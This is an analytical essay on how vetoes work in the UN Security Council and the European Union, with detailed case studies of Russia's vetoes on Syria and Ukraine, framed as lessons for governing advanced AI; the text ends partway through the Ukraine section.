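# Vetoes in the UN Security Council and the European Union, and what they predict for governing advanced AI

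## How the two vetoes work and why they exist

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent, namely China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Council decisions bind all UN members, and any permanent member can block a decision on a matter of substance by itself. The European Union has 27 member states, whose governments decide most matters by a large majority, but any one of them can block a decision on foreign policy or taxation.

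In both the UN Security Council and the European Union, a veto is one member's power to block a decision that otherwise has enough support to pass. The word does not appear in the UN's founding treaty, as James (2024) notes in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, a legal history of the UN's founding. Anyone designing an international institution to govern advanced AI must decide, as the UN's founders did in 1945, whether a state whose membership is indispensable may also block the institution's decisions.

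### Voting in the Security Council

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each Security Council member one vote. A proposal on a procedural matter passes with any nine votes in favour, but a proposal on any other matter needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

A permanent member's vote against a draft on a matter of substance is a veto only if at least nine members vote in favour. If a draft gets eight votes in favour and the United States or Russia votes against it, it fails for lack of votes, and nobody has vetoed it. A permanent member therefore doesn't need to cast a veto if it can persuade six other members to withhold their support. The elected members can also block a draft together. Even when all five permanent members support a draft, it needs the votes of four elected members, so seven of the ten can stop it.

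Procedural votes cover the agenda, adjournments, invitations to speak and similar business. A permanent member could extend its veto by insisting that a procedural question is one of substance. In 1945 the great powers declared that the decision on whether a question was procedural was also open to veto, which diplomats came to call the double veto. The United Nations' *Article 27*, the organisation's record of Council practice up to 1954, shows that it worked unevenly. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to make a decision. In May 1948 eight members voted to treat a proposal on Czechoslovakia as procedural and the Soviet Union voted against. The French president of the Council ruled that the Soviet vote had blocked this, and only six members voted to overturn his ruling. In September 1950 nine members voted to treat an invitation to the People's Republic of China as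 procedural. The Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, voted against, but the British president ruled that the invitation was procedural, and nobody voted to overturn his ruling. In both cases the president's ruling stood because fewer than seven members voted to reverse it.

The Council has always allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. According to the same record, it adopted 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 with at least one permanent member abstaining. When the Council recommended Israel's admission on such a vote in 1949, some elected members objected that practice could not amend the Charter, but they did not press the point. The United Nations' public guide *Voting System* describes abstention as the choice of a permanent member that does not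 fully agree with a text but does not wish to veto it. A resolution can pass even when four permanent members abstain, as resolution 2504 did in 2020 for the first time since 1973, according to the website of *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a standard handbook.

A permanent member's absence does not block a resolution either. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January to August 1950 to protest who held China's seat, and the Council adopted its resolutions on the invasion of South Korea during the boycott. The Soviet Union called them illegal, but the other members replied that absence counts as abstention.

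Article 27 also limits the veto in its last clause, under which a party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting". According to *In Hindsight* (2014) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that monitors the Council, this duty applies only when the decision is substantive and concerns a dispute to which the Council member is a party. The decision must also fall under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a related provision on regional settlement. The duty does not cover decisions under Chapter VII, which deals with sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member may always veto enforcement against itself.

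Even within those bounds, the duty to abstain has lapsed. Only six states have ever acknowledged it, explicitly or implicitly, by abstaining: France, the United Kingdom, Egypt, India, Pakistan and, most recently, Argentina in June 1960. One reason is that somebody has to decide whether a dispute exists. In February 1946 members argued over whether that decision could itself be vetoed, which would let the accused state cancel its own duty to abstain. The Council declined to settle the point, and France and Britain abstained voluntarily while denying that they were parties to any dispute. The clearest modern test came in March 2014, when Russia vetoed a draft that declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid and urged a peaceful resolution of the dispute. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) places the draft within Chapter VI and records that no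 member claimed at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine raised the clause only months later. The other permanent members had a reason to stay silent, since they have an interest in keeping their own votes.

After a veto, the matter can move to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly can hold an emergency special session, a meeting called because a veto has stopped the Council from acting, but it can only recommend measures, not compel them. Since 2022 it has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, which puts the reasons for the veto on record but does not overturn it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the most recent of these debates took place on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia had blocked a panel of sanctions experts.

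### Why the great powers demanded a veto and the others accepted it

The 1945 rule reduced the number of states with a veto. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, decisions generally required the agreement of every member present. James counts up to 15 potential vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly, and he ranks the universal veto among the League's worst weaknesses. When China sought collective action over Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria, Japan could block a condemnation.

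James shows that the leaders of all four wartime powers (the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and China) wanted a veto, contrary to the common account that Stalin forced it on reluctant Western allies. They disagreed on the narrower question of whether a permanent member should lose its vote when it was a party to the dispute. The Soviet Union rejected this restriction because the League had expelled it over its war against Finland, and it expected to have no friends on the new Council. The United States and Britain could accept the restriction more easily, since they could count on finding allies there.

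The United States had its own reason to want a veto on the use of force. In 1919 and 1920 the Senate had kept the country out of the League, partly from fear that membership would drag it into other states' wars. After the powers failed to agree on voting at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, the State Department official Alger Hiss circulated a draft memorandum for President Roosevelt. Under its preferred rule, a party to a dispute could not vote on peaceful settlement, but American armed forces could not be used without American consent. If the Soviets and the British insisted on a full veto, the draft recommended accepting it only as a temporary measure, perhaps for a fixed number of years. The Charter included no such time limit. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled on what became Article 27, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful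 settlement.

At the San Francisco conference, the sponsoring powers publicly justified the veto in a joint statement, reprinted in the United Nations Yearbook for 1946–47. Their central argument was that the permanent members would carry the main burden of any enforcement the Council ordered, and could not be expected to take on that duty "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They also answered the objection that this might justify a veto on sanctions or war but hardly on an inquiry. They said an inquiry can start a chain of events, because once the Council has investigated and found a danger to peace, it must go further or fail in its responsibilities. The veto therefore had to apply from the first step. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, later defended the rule on different grounds, arguing that a decision taken against the determined opposition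 of a permanent member would mean war.

Smaller states attacked the chain-of-events argument in particular. Their delegates put 23 written questions to the sponsors. They had some success. The Press Association's *Veto on Discussion* reported that in early June the Soviet Union dropped its claim that one member could keep a dispute from being discussed. Australia then proposed to remove the veto from peaceful settlement entirely but keep it for enforcement. The amendment failed, with 10 votes for, 20 against, 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent.

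Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, had foreseen this. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable sent home two days before the vote, he predicted that "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". The pressure was the prospect of having no organisation at all. According to the Otago Daily Times' *San Francisco Talks* (1945), great-power delegations were saying that Russia would not ratify an amended text. Evatt read the many abstentions as proof that the conference agreed with him, but he had an interest in reading them that way, and some Latin American delegates later resented the suggestion that they had acted under pressure. Even if all fifteen abstainers had voted with him, the amendment would have failed, because it needed two thirds and the result would have been 25 to 20.

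The smaller states did obtain a General Assembly with the right to discuss any matter within the Charter, and a declaration that the organisation would not compel a state to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to withdraw. It remains an open question how much of the veto was necessary to create the UN. James makes a good case that its scope could have been different, since American, British and Chinese drafts had all required parties to a dispute to abstain. There is much less evidence that Moscow or the US Senate would have accepted membership without any veto.

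### Unanimity in the European Union

EU governments make decisions in two bodies. Ministers from each member state meet in the Council of the EU, and heads of state or government meet in the European Council. The Council of the EU usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must normally include at least four states, so that three large countries cannot block a decision on population alone.

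In EU foreign policy, Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union makes unanimity the general rule, so one vote against defeats a decision, but an abstention does not. A government can also use "constructive abstention", formally declaring that it is staying out. It then need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. If the states that declare this include at least a third of the members and represent at least a third of the EU's population, the decision fails. By contrast, a permanent member of the Security Council that abstains is still bound by what the others adopt.

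Article 31 allows qualified majority voting in a few cases, such as when ministers carry out a decision the EU has already taken unanimously. Even then, a government can stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Decisions with military or defence implications always need unanimity.

Article 113 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires unanimity to harmonise indirect taxes such as value added tax and excise duties. Article 115 requires it for directives that align national laws affecting the single market, and the EU uses this article for direct taxes, including taxes on companies. Most single-market law passes by qualified majority under Article 114, but that article excludes tax.

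In mid-1965 France, under President de Gaulle, stopped attending the Council of the six-member European Economic Community. It was in dispute with its partners over farm funding, and it opposed the wider use of majority voting that the founding treaty scheduled for 1966. The six ended the boycott in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise, which said that where very important national interests were at stake, they would try to find a solution that all could accept. France held that the talks must then continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not, and the text noted the difference. The compromise never amended the treaty, but for most of the next two decades governments avoided outvoting one another, and the power to block spread well beyond the subjects for which the treaty required unanimity.

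When a member state is reluctant to go further, at least nine others can use enhanced cooperation to adopt rules that bind only themselves. This is a last resort, and other members may join later. The Council of the EU authorises it by qualified majority in most subjects, including tax, but must decide unanimously in foreign policy.

### Changing the rules

In both systems, states that hold a veto can block attempts to remove it. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". A conference to review the Charter under Article 109 is easier to call, because no single state can prevent it, but any changes it recommends need the same ratification. Evatt recognized in 1945 that states that accepted the veto in the hope of reforming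 it had also accepted a veto over the reform.

The UN Charter can be amended when the permanent members are willing to accept the result. In 1965 an amendment enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the required majority from seven votes to nine, but left the veto unchanged.

Passerelle clauses let EU governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without a full treaty amendment, which every member state would have to ratify. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union contains one for foreign policy, and Article 48 contains a general one that can apply to taxation. Both exclude defence and require a unanimous decision of the European Council, so a government that wants to keep its veto on tax can block the change. The general clause also requires the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can stop its use by objecting within six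 months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed moving parts of foreign policy to qualified majority in 2018 and taxation in 2019.

### Safer to join, harder to decide

States accept such rules because a strict voting rule protects them from being outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises the legal scholars Posner and Sykes's account of the trade-off. As the share of members who must agree rises, decisions become harder to reach, but the risk that a majority will exploit the rest falls. Unanimity therefore makes states more willing to join an organisation but slows its decisions, while majority rule speeds decisions but may keep away the states most likely to lose votes. The overview describes itself as a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, but its account closely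 fits the bargaining of 1945. It also cites Blake and Payton's finding, from some 300 organisations, that security bodies are more likely than others to require unanimity.

A veto rule that is tolerable among five holders can be a serious obstacle among 27, because each additional holder is another chance for a proposal to fail. Suppose each holder has a 95% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the others. Five holders would all accept it about 77% of the time, and 27 holders about 25% of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, and they rewrite proposals until the doubters can accept them, so these figures are not estimates of actual success rates.

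Who gains from a failed vote depends on the default, which is what happens if no decision is adopted. When the Security Council considers new sanctions, the default is no sanctions, so a veto protects the target. A peacekeeping mission ends when its mandate expires, so vetoing a renewal can close it. Snapback reverses the default for sanctions already lifted. They return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto helps to bring them back.

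A government can also block one decision to win a concession on another, which is called linkage. Its vote then reveals little about what it thinks of the text being voted on. Voting records also miss unrecorded vetoes, which occur when sponsors drop or weaken a proposal because they expect a veto. The UN's record of early practice notes several occasions when the Council did not vote on admitting new members for this reason. Some recorded vetoes block less than they appear to because the majority finds a workaround, which is a lawful route to all or part of the blocked result through another body, another legal basis or a smaller group of states.

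## Syria: vetoes that shielded an ally, 2011 to 2023

Protests against President Bashar al-Assad began in Syria in March 2011, and his government's violent response led to civil war. Russia, Assad's main ally on the Security Council, vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023. China joined 10 of those vetoes, and no other permanent member vetoed a draft on Syria in those years. These totals come from counting the votes in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), a list of every veto since 1946.

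| Date | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Oct 2011 | Condemn the crackdown on protesters | 9–2–4 | Russia, China |
| 4 Feb 2012 | Back the Arab League's peace plan | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 19 Jul 2012 | Extend the observer mission and threaten sanctions | 11–2–2 | Russia, China |
| 22 May 2014 | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
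| 8 Oct 2016 | Stop the bombing of Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 5 Dec 2016 | Impose a truce of at least a week in Aleppo | 11–3–1 | Russia, China |
| 28 Feb 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical weapons | 9–3–3 | Russia, China |
| 12 Apr 2017 | Demand cooperation with an inquiry into the Khan Shaykhun attack | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 Oct 2017 | Extend the chemical weapons inquiry by a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
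| 16 Nov 2017 | Extend the same inquiry by a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 17 Nov 2017 | Extend the same inquiry by 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 Apr 2018 | Create a new chemical weapons inquiry | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 19 Sep 2019 | Impose a ceasefire in Idlib | 12–2–1 | Russia, China |
| 20 Dec 2019 | Renew aid through three border crossings | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 7 Jul 2020 | Renew aid through two crossings for a year | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
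| 10 Jul 2020 | Renew aid through two crossings for six months | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 8 Jul 2022 | Renew aid through one crossing for a year | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Renew aid through one crossing for nine months | 13–1–1 | Russia |

The draft resolutions of October 2011 and February 2017 each got exactly the nine votes needed to pass. If one supporter had abstained, either draft would have failed without a veto.

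### Libya and the first three vetoes

Russia explained its first veto of a Syria resolution by pointing to Libya. In March 2011 Russia and China had abstained on resolution 1973, which authorised states to use "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. NATO and its partners then bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces until rebels overthrew him, and Tripoli fell about six weeks before the Council voted on Syria. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that in Libya a demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011). He was alarmed that NATO might treat this as a model. China put more weight on non-interference and warned that sanctions could make the crisis worse.

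The complaint about Libya had substance. South Africa had voted for the Libyan mandate, but its ambassador said it abstained on the Syrian draft because states had gone far beyond what earlier Council texts allowed. In 2016 the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the Libyan operation had drifted from protecting civilians into regime change.

That argument is much weaker against the draft that Russia and China blocked. The draft condemned human rights violations, demanded an end to the violence, and said that after 30 days the Council would consider its options, including measures under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers sanctions and other steps short of armed force. Even sanctions would have needed another resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. The sponsors had already removed sanctions from the draft, and they amended it three times to meet Russian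 and Chinese concerns, according to *Security Council action on Syria blocked*, a notice from UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. The threat of a veto had therefore weakened the draft before Russia and China vetoed it.

Russia's better argument was that other governments might later use the text to justify military intervention. The sponsors had refused to add language ruling out such intervention, as both Russia and South Africa complained. In 2003 the United States and Britain had justified invading Iraq partly by citing years-old Council resolutions, so a government could reasonably worry even about a text that authorised nothing by itself. The great powers had reasoned similarly at San Francisco when they insisted that the veto must apply from the first step. But this reasoning can justify blocking almost any text, and Churkin himself said that the dispute was over political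 approaches rather than wording.

On 4 February 2012 Russia and China vetoed a Moroccan draft resolution that supported the Arab League's plan for Syria. The other 13 members voted in favour, including India and South Africa, which had abstained in October. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), Portugal's ambassador pointed out that the text neither imposed sanctions nor allowed the use of force. Russia called the draft unbalanced because it did not propose how to end attacks by armed groups, although it did demand that both the government and the opposition stop all violence. Russia's other objection, that influential states were pressing for regime change, was better founded, because the Arab League's plan of 22 January called on Assad to hand powers to his deputy. The vetoes more clearly protected Assad's position than protected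 Syria from invasion.

In July 2012, Russia and China cast their third veto on Syria, this time over a UN mission they had helped to create. The Council had agreed unanimously in April to send unarmed observers, whose mandate was now about to expire. Western members proposed to extend it for 45 days under Chapter VII, with a threat of sanctions if the government did not stop using heavy weapons and pull its forces back from towns within ten days. According to *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), the UN's official summary of the meeting, Britain denied that this opened the way to war, saying that the text did not invoke the Charter's provision on military force. Russia answered that the sponsors had once again failed to exclude intervention. Pakistan abstained, saying that the Council should have set aside the divisive question of Chapter VII to keep the mission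 going.

The next day, the Council unanimously extended the mission for a final 30 days without threatening sanctions, and said it would renew the mission again only if the violence fell (United Nations, 2012). The violence did not fall, and the mission closed in August. France's ambassador had admitted that the sponsors forced the July vote knowing that Russia and China would block it. They wanted the refusal on record, but the public defeat also showed Assad that he need not fear sanctions from the Council.

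### The resolutions Russia accepted

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons to international inspectors. The Council adopted the plan unanimously on 27 September as resolution 2118. The resolution required Syria to destroy its stockpile but did not identify who had carried out the attack. If Syria failed to comply, the Council was to impose measures under Chapter VII, but that would take another vote, in which Russia could use its veto.

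Russia had good reasons to agree, since the plan averted American strikes and depended on Assad staying in office to carry it out. The pressure behind the plan came from the threat of those strikes, which Russia could not veto. By mid-2014 Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, a large result for a Council that had failed to agree on a condemnation. Later attacks showed that Syria had not given up all of its chemical weapons.

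On 22 February 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2139, which demanded that all parties let aid cross borders and front lines. It imposed no sanctions and made only a general promise of further steps if the parties did not comply. The Syrian government went on obstructing convoys, and in July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2165, which authorised UN agencies to bring aid through four named border crossings after notifying the government, without requiring its consent. This overrode Syrian sovereignty in a limited way. The authorisation lasted 180 days, provided for UN inspection of the cargo, and gave no state permission to use force.

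### The referral to the International Criminal Court

Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could prosecute Syrian nationals for crimes committed in Syria only if Syria accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the situation to it. France proposed a referral in May 2014, with 65 co-sponsors. Russia and China vetoed it, while the other 13 Council members voted for it.

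Churkin again cited Libya, which the Council had referred to the court in February 2011 with Russian and Chinese votes. He said that referral had thrown "oil on the fire" and that the court had ignored NATO's bombing. The United Nations' *Referral of Syria to International Criminal Court Fails* (2014) also reports that he accused the United States of hypocrisy for promoting referrals without being a party to the court. China said that a referral without Syria's consent would violate Syria's judicial sovereignty and damage the prospects for peace talks in Geneva. France and Lithuania replied that there was no peace process left to damage.

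The charge of double standards had some basis. Like the referrals of Darfur and Libya, the draft exempted nationals of other states that were not members of the court, which would have protected Americans. John Quigley, an American professor of international law, saw some merit in the Russian and Chinese objections on practical grounds, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Reaches Dead End in Resolving Syrian Crisis* (2014). But the draft covered crimes by every side in the war, including the armed groups whose violence Russia accused the West of overlooking, and a referral could not have authorised military action. Russia could have asked for a wider referral if it objected to one-sidedness, but it rejected the court's involvement altogether.

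### Aleppo

Russia joined the war in September 2015, when its air force began bombing in support of Assad. Until then its vetoes had protected an ally. In October 2016 France and Spain asked the Council to stop all bombing and military flights over Aleppo, where Russian and Syrian aircraft were attacking the rebel-held east. Russia, which held the Council's presidency at the time, vetoed the draft.

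According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Two Draft Resolutions on Syria*, Churkin complained that no permanent member had ever been asked to vote for a resolution on its own conduct without its prior consent. He was wrong, because the veto list kept by SCProcedure includes a 1980 draft on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, vetoed by the Soviet Union, and a 1986 draft on American air attacks on Libya, vetoed by the United States. His more practical objection was that the flight ban was vague, since the draft did not specify, for example, whether it covered reconnaissance.

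Russia put its own draft to the vote at the same meeting. It called for a ceasefire but not an end to the bombing, and failed by four votes to nine, so Western members did not need to veto it. In December Russia and China vetoed another draft, which the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution to End Attacks on Aleppo* describes as calling for a truce of at least a week and immediate humanitarian access. Government forces took most of eastern Aleppo over the following days. On 19 December, too late to affect the outcome of the battle, the Council unanimously agreed to send observers to monitor the evacuation already under way.

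### The inquiry into chemical weapons

In August 2015 the Council had unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to identify who was behind chemical attacks. The organisation's own inspectors could determine whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. By October 2016 the mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent.

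In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on people and companies connected with the Syrian attacks. The Council had promised such consequences in Resolution 2118, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions. Russia said that the evidence was inadequate and that sanctions would harm the peace talks. The votes of 2013 and 2017 show that a permanent member can support a threat at little risk when it can later veto carrying it out.

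On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Eight days later Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that Syria cooperate with the investigation. In October it vetoed a one-year extension of the inquiry, saying the Council should first read the report due that week. The report blamed the Syrian government. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second draft that would have extended the inquiry for a year.

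Russia fairly criticized the inquiry's methods, since the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and relied on samples, images and interviews. The investigators said that a visit would have been dangerous and that they had enough other evidence. Russia wanted them to visit the site and backed a rival draft that would have given them new instructions, but it did not get enough votes. Japan then proposed extending the inquiry by 30 days while members looked for a compromise. Russia vetoed that as well, on 17 November, and the inquiry ended. Russia would have had little reason to refuse the extra month if its main concern had been better methods.

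The argument from Libya hardly applies here either. An inquiry can produce findings that others use to justify force, but the United States had struck a Syrian air base in April without waiting for this one. China, which had resisted sanctions and the court referral on grounds of sovereignty, abstained on all the drafts about investigations, and Russia vetoed them alone.

In April 2018, after a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to create a new body to identify the perpetrators of such attacks. *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria*, published by the news site JusticeInfo, lists this as Russia's twelfth veto on the war. Two months later, the member states of the chemical weapons agency gave the agency the job of identifying perpetrators. No member state can veto the agency's decisions.

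### From four border crossings to Syrian consent

After 2018 most of the vetoes concerned aid to areas outside government control. The Council's July 2014 authorisation let UN convoys cross the border without Syria's permission, but it lapsed unless the Council renewed it at regular intervals. Russia could therefore offer the other members a choice between a smaller authorisation and none.

In December 2019 Belgium, Germany and Kuwait proposed to keep three of the four crossings, two from Turkey and one from Iraq. They dropped the fourth, from Jordan, because the government had retaken the area it served. Russia and China vetoed the draft. In January 2020, hours before the authorisation expired, the Council adopted resolution 2504, which kept only the two Turkish crossings, for six months instead of a year. Those were essentially the terms of a Russian draft that had failed in December. The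 loss of the Iraqi crossing at Al Yarubiyah most affected north-eastern Syria, where health services had depended on it for medical supplies.

The same thing happened in July 2020, when Russia and China vetoed two attempts to keep both Turkish crossings open, first for a year and then for six months. Russia's rival draft got four votes. The Council then kept a single crossing, Bab al-Hawa, open for a year, by 12 votes to none with three abstentions. In July 2022 Russia alone vetoed another one-year renewal, and the Council then accepted six months, with any further extension requiring a new vote. Russia's own draft that summer got only two votes in favour, according to SCProcedure's tables of rival drafts. Russia persuaded very few members, but each compromise moved towards its position because the other members feared the authorisation expiring much more than Russia did.

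Russia and China argued that cross-border aid had been an emergency exception to Syrian sovereignty, and that as the government regained territory, aid should go through Damascus and across the front lines. Russia added that armed groups in Idlib were diverting supplies. The argument about regained territory was reasonable for the disused Jordanian crossing. It was a much weaker reason to close routes into areas the government still did not control, because the government had a long record of withholding permission for convoys, and UN officials said deliveries across the front lines could not replace those from Turkey.

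In July 2023 Brazil and Switzerland proposed authorising aid through Bab al-Hawa for nine more months. Russia vetoed their text and proposed six months instead, which again got two votes. This time the Council found no compromise, and the authorisation lapsed. Syria then offered the UN its consent to use the crossing for six months, and convoys resumed in September after weeks of negotiation over the conditions. Syria had already opened two other crossings from Turkey after the earthquake of February 2023. More routes were now open than the Council had authorised since 2020, but the Syrian government could close any of them. Some international lawyers had argued since 2014 that the UN didn't need the Council's authorisation where a government was arbitrarily refusing aid to civilians, but UN agencies weren't willing to take the legal and physical risks of acting without it.

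### An evidence body without a court

The General Assembly partly worked around the blocked referral. On 21 December 2016, it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to collect and preserve evidence of the most serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011. The Mechanism also prepares case files for courts that have jurisdiction. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers but could not veto the resolution.

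The mechanism cannot charge anyone, issue arrest warrants or compel a government to cooperate, and it had no court of its own to send its files to. It could help national prosecutors, mainly in European countries whose laws allow trials for certain grave crimes committed anywhere. In January 2022 a German court in Koblenz convicted Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, of crimes against humanity. Such trials reach suspects who have travelled abroad, but Assad and his senior commanders stayed in Syria. The head of the mechanism could visit Damascus only after Assad's government fell in December 2024.

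### Two pledges of restraint

The Syrian vetoes also strengthened two campaigns to limit the veto without amending the Charter. One began in 2013, when France proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily suspend their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. In 2015 France and Mexico issued a political declaration to that effect, which more than 100 states have since supported, though France is the only permanent member among them. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, had suggested an exception for when a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake. The other powers were unlikely to agree without this exception, but Russia could have claimed that it covered Syria.

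The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group, an alliance of small and medium-sized states, presented a code of conduct in October 2015. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code applies to both elected and permanent Council members and has no exception for vital interests, although each state judges for itself whether a draft is credible. More than 120 states have signed, including France and the United Kingdom but not China, Russia or the United States.

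Neither pledge is legally binding, and neither changed a vote on Syria, because the two states that cast the vetoes had not joined them. France and Britain gave up little in practice, since both last cast a veto in December 1989, according to SCProcedure, a quarter of a century before the code appeared.

### What can be said about lives lost

Diplomats at Council meetings often cited the number of deaths in Syria when they discussed the vetoes. In February 2012 the American ambassador said that an estimated 3,000 more civilians had died since the first veto and that those who had blocked action would be responsible for any further bloodshed. By May 2014 France and Lithuania were citing a total of 160,000 dead. The UN human rights office later estimated that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years. These figures show how many people died while the Council was divided,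 but not how many would have lived if it had agreed.

Whether the vetoes led to more deaths depends on what Assad and Russia would have done if the drafts had passed, and most of the drafts included no way to make them comply. The Syrian government ignored much of what the Council did adopt, including its demands on heavy weapons in 2012 and on aid in February 2014. On Aleppo, a Russian government willing to let the draft pass would probably have been willing to stop bombing anyway. The deaths there resulted from Russia's decision to fight, which also led it to veto the draft. In Russia's own scenario, a first resolution would have led to a Libyan-style intervention, and nobody knows whether such a war would have killed fewer people or more.

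The vetoes may still have led to deaths. Because of them, the Syrian government could expect to face neither UN sanctions nor the International Criminal Court. They also ended an inquiry that might have made commanders more cautious about using chemical weapons. The size of that effect is unknown, partly because the United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions throughout. The link between vetoes and deaths is most direct for aid, since the loss of an authorisation closed a particular route to particular hospitals. Even there, anyone counting the deaths caused by a closed crossing would have to separate them from deaths caused by the fighting, the pandemic and shortages of money, and allow for supplies that arrived by other roads.

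## Ukraine and Iran: permanent members voting on their own wars

Russia's vetoes on Syria mostly protected an allied government, but its vetoes on Ukraine have concerned its own conduct, from the seizure of Crimea in 2014 to the invasion of 2022. The United States has also been voting on its own war since 28 February 2026, when it and Israel attacked Iran.

### Russia's vetoes

These were the Council's main contested votes on Ukraine:

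| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Mar 2014 | Declare the Crimean referendum invalid | 13–1–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 29 Jul 2015 | Create a tribunal for the destruction of flight MH17 | 11–1–3 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 25 Feb 2022 | Deplore the invasion and order Russia to withdraw | 11–1–3 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 27 Feb 2022 | Call an emergency special session | 11–1–3 | Adopted; procedural, so no veto |
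| 23 Mar 2022 | Russian draft on humanitarian aid | 2–0–13 | Too few votes |
| 30 Sep 2022 | Condemn the referendums in four occupied regions | 10–1–4 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 2 Nov 2022 | Russian draft for an inquiry into alleged biological weapons work | 2–3–10 | Too few votes |
| 27 Mar 2023 | Russian draft for an inquiry into the Nord Stream pipeline explosions | 3–0–12 | Too few votes |
| 24 Feb 2025 | American draft urging a swift end to the war | 10–0–5 | Adopted, after Russia vetoed two amendments |

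The Council voted on Crimea the day before the peninsula, by then under Russian military control, held a referendum on joining Russia. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that a coup in Kyiv had left a legal vacuum and that Crimeans had a right to self-determination. China abstained. Russia annexed Crimea three days after the Council vote.

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by pro-Russian separatists, killing all 298 people on board. The Council unanimously demanded accountability that month, but a year later Russia vetoed the tribunal that Malaysia and four other states had proposed. Russia argued that the criminal investigation was unfinished, that investigators had limited Russia's involvement, and that the Council had never created a tribunal for a single air disaster. The first argument was reasonable in 2015, but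 Russia kept rejecting the investigators' findings after the investigation ended.

The Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, prosecuted the case itself. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in their absence. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the verdict has put nobody in prison. A tribunal created by the Security Council could have required every state to cooperate, although Russia would probably have refused. In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, where no state has a veto, upheld a complaint that Russia had breached aviation law.

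Russia held the Council's monthly presidency when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, chaired the meeting at which he vetoed the draft resolution on the invasion. Russia described the war as a special operation to protect people in the eastern Donbas region and claimed self-defence. The sponsors had replaced "condemns" with "deplores" and dropped a reference to Chapter VII, hoping to win over doubtful members. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 30 September, the day President Putin signed treaties annexing four Ukrainian regions, Russia vetoed a draft condemning the referendums it had organised there.

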